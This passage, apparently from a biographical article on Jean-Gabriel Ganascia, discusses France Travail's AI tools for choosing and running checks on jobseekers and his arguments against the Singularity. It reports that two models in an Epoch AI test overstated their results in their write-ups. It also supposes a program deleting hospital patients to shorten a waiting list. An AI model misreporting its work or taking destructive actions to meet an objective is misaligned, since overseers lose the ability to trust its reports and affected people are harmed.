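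By 2026 the dispute had moved to checks on whether people were really looking for work. These checks can lead to the loss of benefits. FO France Travail (2026), another union branch, objected to the agency's plan to increase them from 500,000 in 2023 to 1.5 million in 2027, and accused management of turning advisers into police. In *Face à l’IA et aux nouvelles technologies* (2026), the union demanded more staff and no new AI tools without the agreement of the people who would use them.

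One of the agency's new tools helps choose whom to check. Martin (2026) reports in *France Travail* that the agency submitted it to the ethics committee in December 2025. According to Bernard (2026), in *France Travail veut utiliser une IA pour surveiller les chômeurs*, the tool was trained on about 60,000 past checks and uses 26 variables, including education, cancelled appointments and previous failures to meet obligations. It uses these variables to rank files by how likely they are to need closer examination.

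The tool could create a loop like the one Ganascia described in 2016. The agency finds failures only among people it checks, and it aims some checks at particular groups, such as people in insecure work. If those groups are over-represented in the 60,000 cases, the program may keep selecting them for checks, and the new failures inspectors find will seem to confirm its ranking. The agency also checks some people at random, which would reduce the problem if the training data included enough of those cases.

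A second tool would help with the check itself. The agency presented it to the ethics committee on 30 June 2026, and the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net made the presentation public in *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026). At first, the tool would summarise a jobseeker's file and flag points for the inspector. It would not start checks or contact jobseekers, and staff would still approve any sanction. By 2030, however, the agency aims to automate the whole process, from selecting people to carrying out the checks. La Quadrature du Net wants the project withdrawn.

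According to Bernard, France Travail answered that any sanctions would still be based on an adviser's individual examination of the person's situation. But the agency wants to carry out 400,000 more checks in 2027 than in 2026 without hiring more staff. If the total staff time for checks stays the same, the average time per check will have to fall by about 27%. An adviser in a hurry may rely on the summary instead of reading the file, and miss whatever the program left out.

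Both tools may also conflict with the charter's first commitment. Failing to look for work is not obviously a malicious practice, so the agency would need to show that the checks serve jobseekers' legitimate interests. It makes this kind of argument when it claims that the new tools will improve its support for them. Full automation by 2030 would be harder to reconcile with the promise to limit automated decisions to routine tasks, unless a person still examined every case that could lead to a sanction.

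The committee does not appear to have published an opinion on either tool. Its members may have objected, asked for changes or raised no concerns, so the agency's consultation with them is not evidence that Ganascia or the committee approved.

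## Books and public arguments about AI

### Before the book

Ganascia has written about AI for general readers since *L'âme-machine* (1990). He is best known for rejecting the idea of the technological Singularity, the moment when machines are supposed to outgrow human control. He had held that position for at least twelve years when he published a book on the subject in 2017.

In the 2005 lecture text *Ethique et technologies de l'information*, Ganascia attacked two predictions of disaster. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had announced that "artilects", intelligent artificial beings like those he was studying in his laboratory, would destroy humanity. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun, had warned in *Wired* that spreading nanotechnology would cause an ecological catastrophe. Ganascia wrote that these predictions had "absolument aucun fondement rationnel" (absolutely no rational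 basis) and accused both men of using ethics as a pretext for sensationalism.

Ganascia thought the greatest risks lay in the social, political and economic changes that technology brings. One of his examples was Google's advertising, which showed paid links to competitors when people searched for the French travel agency Bourse des voyages. The agency had won a case against Google in the French courts. He asked how anyone could check the honesty of the people who design and run search engines. He also worried about companies and governments combining bank, health and telephone records, and about online debate that rewards emotion over reasoning.

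These concerns have held up well. But he gave little argument for dismissing Joy and de Garis beyond a comparison with the "millennium bug", which he took as proof that the public exaggerates technical risks. The comparison is weak because programmers had spent years fixing the bug before 2000.

By 2014 Ganascia had begun to challenge the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a Singularity. Kurzweil says he is only repeating what the mathematician John von Neumann said about the exponential growth of technology. Ganascia told Gras that von Neumann had actually said that technology can grow exponentially without being able to surpass people. He added that the founders of AI in the 1950s had wanted to study intelligence by reproducing its different aspects separately, but that the public soon took this for a plan to build an intelligent being.

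### Growth and speed

Seuil published *Le mythe de la Singularité* in 2017, in a popular science series edited by the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond. The book won that year's Roberval prize, an award for French-language works about technology, and Hayakawa published a Japanese translation the same year. Seuil's description of the book names the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who predict the Singularity, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among those who worry about it.

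Forecasts of the singularity usually start from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sixty years at that rate means 30 doublings, or roughly a billion times as many transistors. Believers extend this trend until computers overtake the brain. Kurzweil's best-known date for the singularity is 2045.

Ganascia first objects to extrapolating Moore's law, which describes what chipmakers have achieved so far. Nothing guarantees that they will keep it up. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, take much of their case from his book and point out that engineers cannot shrink components forever. They also describe how the heads of Nvidia and Intel, who both had chips to sell, disagreed in 2022. Nvidia's declared Moore's law over, and within days Intel's insisted that it still held.

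Leroux and Larivée also find it paradoxical that the forecast's supporters predict a sudden break in history by assuming that past growth will continue smoothly. But a steady cause can have an abrupt effect, as when water warms gradually and then boils. In the version of the Singularity that worries many researchers, the break comes when AI becomes good enough to design better AI. That could happen even if chips stopped improving, because progress also comes from better algorithms and from using more chips.

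The second objection is that faster hardware is not greater intelligence. A calculator that runs a thousand times faster still does only arithmetic. The objection is sound and defeats any forecast based on transistor counts alone, but more speed can still change what programs are able to do. In his article for The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Ganascia himself attributes the revival of AI since 2010 to computing power, which made it possible to train neural networks on enormous quantities of data. Those networks could recognise speech and images far better than earlier programs.

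### Can machines discover anything?

According to Leroux and Larivée, Ganascia also argues in his book that machines only process what people already know and do not generate knowledge. On this view, a program that detects cancer on an X-ray, for example, applies medical knowledge that doctors transferred to it.

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with his own research. CHARADE found rules about scurvy that nobody had given it, although people had chosen the features and recorded the cases. He was also more open in The UNESCO Courier, where he wrote that programs were automatically constructing knowledge from masses of data. In his view, sixty years of research had neither proved nor disproved the conjecture of AI's founders that a computer could reproduce every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity.

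Ganascia is more sceptical about machines making art. In the La Réserve Magazine interview *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?* he said that machines would not start imagining things or writing great novels, but could simulate parts of the creative process and help people understand them. He gave his team's work on jazz improvisation as an example.

A more defensible version of the claim is that programs learn within a framework people provide and do not invent concepts or methods. Two results from October 2026 test it.

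The first is OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discussed in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that no fast method can reliably tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together from those in which hardly any can, unless a family of famously hard problems also has fast solutions. Proving this requires a construction that turns a problem already known to be hard into such puzzles. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, said the construction in the AI proof was completely new.

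That is an invention by any ordinary standard, so the claim that machines only process known information is false. People posed the question, and the concepts used to answer it came from a century of mathematics, but most human mathematicians also rely on questions and concepts they got from others.

The second result supports Ganascia. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training AI, and compared their results with a recent human method that neither had been exposed to ("Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", October 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

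One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check every step of a proof, whereas a researcher testing a training method has to choose which experiments to run and interpret noisy results. The Epoch test covers only one method and a few models, so it is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. It is directly relevant to the Singularity, though, because a machine that improves itself has to be good at AI research, and skill at proving theorems may not be enough.

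Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and essayist who co-wrote *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance*, expects AI to surpass the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027. He argues that this has already happened in mathematics, where researchers who thought AI would never solve advanced problems now find that it can outdo them. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes his view of mathematics more plausible, but the Epoch result gives reason to doubt his date for other fields.

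Ganascia could accept some of this, since he had already written in 2018 that machines were exceeding human cognitive abilities in most fields. He disagrees with Alexandre more deeply about what such machines are. Alexandre describes them as an intelligent species with which humanity will have to coexist, while Ganascia thinks they remain tools without a will.

### Autonomy without a will

In The UNESCO Courier, Ganascia distinguishes technical autonomy from moral autonomy. A machine is technically autonomous if a chain of physical causes leads from the information it takes in to its decision, with no person in between. Moral autonomy requires a will of one's own, which machines lack; they pursue the objectives people give them. He concludes that they pose no existential threat to humanity.

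The distinction is useful for deciding who is responsible. If a driverless car hits someone, nobody can blame the car's intentions, so investigators have to look at the people who designed, sold and used it.

Ganascia could be right that machines will never suddenly awaken and seize power, but AI could still pose severe risks that do not depend on a Singularity. A machine can do great harm while pursuing exactly the objective it was given. For instance, a program with access to a hospital's records and a badly written instruction to shorten the waiting list could delete patients from it, without any will or hostility. Many researchers who worry about severe risks from AI have this kind of failure in mind, on a much larger scale. Others worry about people deliberately using capable programs to attack power grids or develop weapons.

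Ganascia's own examples of dangerous AI also include systems that harmed people without having any desires, such as the risk scores he discussed with Froidevaux in 2016.

Ganascia comes closest to a reply in his interview with La Réserve Magazine, where he said that machines do not determine the future and that people will always keep power over decisions. In his view, people are free to use the technology well or badly and are therefore responsible for the result. He warned that bad use could produce "terrifying societies". But people can only use this freedom if they notice a problem in time and can still stop the program. Those who fear losing control doubt that this will always be possible, and his appeal to human freedom does not address that doubt.

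### Gnostics and arsonist firefighters

Ganascia believes the forecast is weak, so its popularity needs explaining. The publisher's description of his book calls the forecast a new millenarianism, a belief in a coming transformation of the world. In the book, he compares it with Gnosticism, a group of religious movements from the first centuries AD. Many Gnostics believed that a lesser god had created a flawed material world and that spirits trapped in it could escape through secret knowledge.

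The Singularity story follows a similar pattern. In it, nature has left people with weak bodies and limited brains, technology will correct the fault, and minds will leave their bodies for computers. It also divides history into a flawed age and a perfected one. Leroux and Larivée add that uploading a mind makes sense only if mind and body are separate, which they find a surprising assumption in an age of neuroscience. Many supporters of uploading would disagree. They think a mind is a pattern of brain activity that another machine could reproduce, much as two computers can run the same program, so uploading requires no separate soul.

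Ganascia's comparison of the technological singularity with Gnosticism may help explain why the idea attracts people, but it cannot show that the idea is false, because a prediction can resemble a religious story and still come true. His case against the singularity therefore depends on his other arguments.

Ganascia calls the leaders of technology companies "pompiers pyromanes", firefighters who start the fires they offer to put out, because they warn of dangerous machines while paying to develop them. According to Leroux and Larivée, he suggests several motives: an addiction to human excess, free publicity and political gain. A company that calls its product powerful enough to threaten humanity is also advertising it. By presenting itself as the responsible party, it may also gain influence over the rules.

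Such visions can also attract public money. Leroux and Larivée cite Ganascia's book on the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the brain on a supercomputer with about a billion in European funding. More than a hundred researchers protested about its management, aims and cost.

Commercial interest is a good reason to check what companies say, but it does not explain why Hawking, a physicist who was not selling AI, was also worried. Companies also have reasons to play down dangers, since warnings can lead to regulation.

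Another sceptic in Paris is the American machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan, who now works at Inria. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper *Libération*, he calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. Like Ganascia in 2005, he prefers to treat AI as an economic and social phenomenon. But he attributes the alarm about AI to naive young employees in Silicon Valley, for whom such talk is commonplace and who gain attention by resigning over it, rather than to the interests of companies, as Ganascia does.

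### Killer robots and the ethics of AI ethics

The distinction between technical and moral autonomy also matters in war. In July 2015, AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose those weapons' targets.

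Ganascia, Catherine Tessier and Thomas Powers examined the letter in detail in *On the Autonomy and Threat of 'Killer Robots'* (2018) and set out their reservations about its claims. The article appeared in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. Tessier works at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and Powers is a philosopher at the University of Delaware.

The quadcopter shows why the word "autonomous" causes confusion. It picks out individual victims, but does so by matching them against a description that people wrote. In Ganascia's terms it has only technical autonomy, so the people who built it and sent it out remain responsible. This is a good reason not to talk about such weapons as if they had intentions, but a weak reason to reject a ban. A quadcopter that mistakes a farmer for a soldier kills him whether or not it has a will, and a government that could send thousands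 of them would need far fewer soldiers willing to take part. Supporters of a ban can therefore accept everything Ganascia says about autonomy, and people can have reservations about the letter without supporting the weapons.

In *The Ethics of the Ethics of AI* (2020), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Powers and Ganascia discuss the difficulties of doing AI ethics properly, including ambiguous concepts, uncertain estimates of risk and the problem of building ethical reasoning into machines. "Autonomy", for example, has both a technical and a moral sense, and a committee that uses the word in both may think it has agreed on something when it has not. Estimating risk is also difficult in the Singularity debate, where ethicists can neglect real dangers by spending time on an imaginary one, or leave people unprepared by wrongly dismissing a real one.

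### Everyday dependence and fabricated images

Ganascia also published a novel on the subject, *Ce matin, maman a été téléchargée* (This morning, Mum was uploaded), in 2019 under the name Gabriel Naëj.

He then returned to the kinds of risk he had described in 2005. He had told La Réserve Magazine that the digital world gives enormous power to forces that answer to nobody, unlike democratic states, which have territories and strict rules. *Servitudes virtuelles* (2022) mainly argues that people become dependent on phones, connected devices and online services that they have freely adopted. The title recalls the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, in which the 16th-century writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why people obey tyrants they could simply stop serving. The parallel is imperfect, because people who need a smartphone to work or deal with a public office can't easily give it up.

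*L'I.A. expliquée aux humains* (2024) introduces AI through a conversation with four imaginary schoolchildren. It begins with the algorithms of Babylon and ends with ChatGPT. Ganascia describes uses of AI in medicine, farming and space exploration, but stresses the large carbon footprint of the computing. He discusses whether machines will surpass people or become conscious, and how to anticipate the major risks they pose.

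On 5 March 2025, he presented the book at the Maison Suger in Paris. The announcement, FMSH's *A.I. explained to humans* (2025), describes a talk largely about generated images. A photograph is a kind of evidence because light from a real object produced it. A generated image can look exactly like a photograph of an event that never happened, and Ganascia warned that the political consequences could be disastrous. He also updated the critic Walter Benjamin's 1930s argument about what happens to art when machines can reproduce it, to account for machines that can now produce the original work.

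That October he gave a joint interview to the magazine *Science et Vie* on the ethics of conversational agents (LaBRI, *Interview in the Science et Vie Special Issue on AI*, 2025). Both statements came a year or more before the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so he was not responding to it in either.

### "Tepid" criticism

Some opponents of technology think Ganascia is far too accommodating. The anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre published an anonymous satire, *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, whose narrator calls him a typical French technocrat, "médiatique et tiède" (media-friendly and tepid). The narrator accuses Ganascia of always adjusting his opinions to the prevailing mood, and mocks the cover of *Servitudes virtuelles*, which shows a hammer breaking a smartphone, as a safe imitation of real revolt.

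Much of the pamphlet is abuse about Ganascia's appearance and supposed vanity. The narrator admits he hasn't read the books, which he is still ordering from a bookshop. He hasn't looked at Ganascia's doctoral work either, but guesses that it must be worthless.

The serious charge comes from the person who commissioned the piece, who used the phrase "critique d'accompagnement" to mean criticism that accompanies a technology without ever trying to stop it. On this view, ethics committees help new systems spread by making them look responsible. Ganascia believes technology can be used well or badly, so he has a reason to take part, because advice might improve how an institution uses it. The group would answer that an institution can take the advice, publish a charter and carry on. France Travail's plan to automate checks on jobseekers gives that answer some support, since its committee can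 advise on the plan but can't block it.
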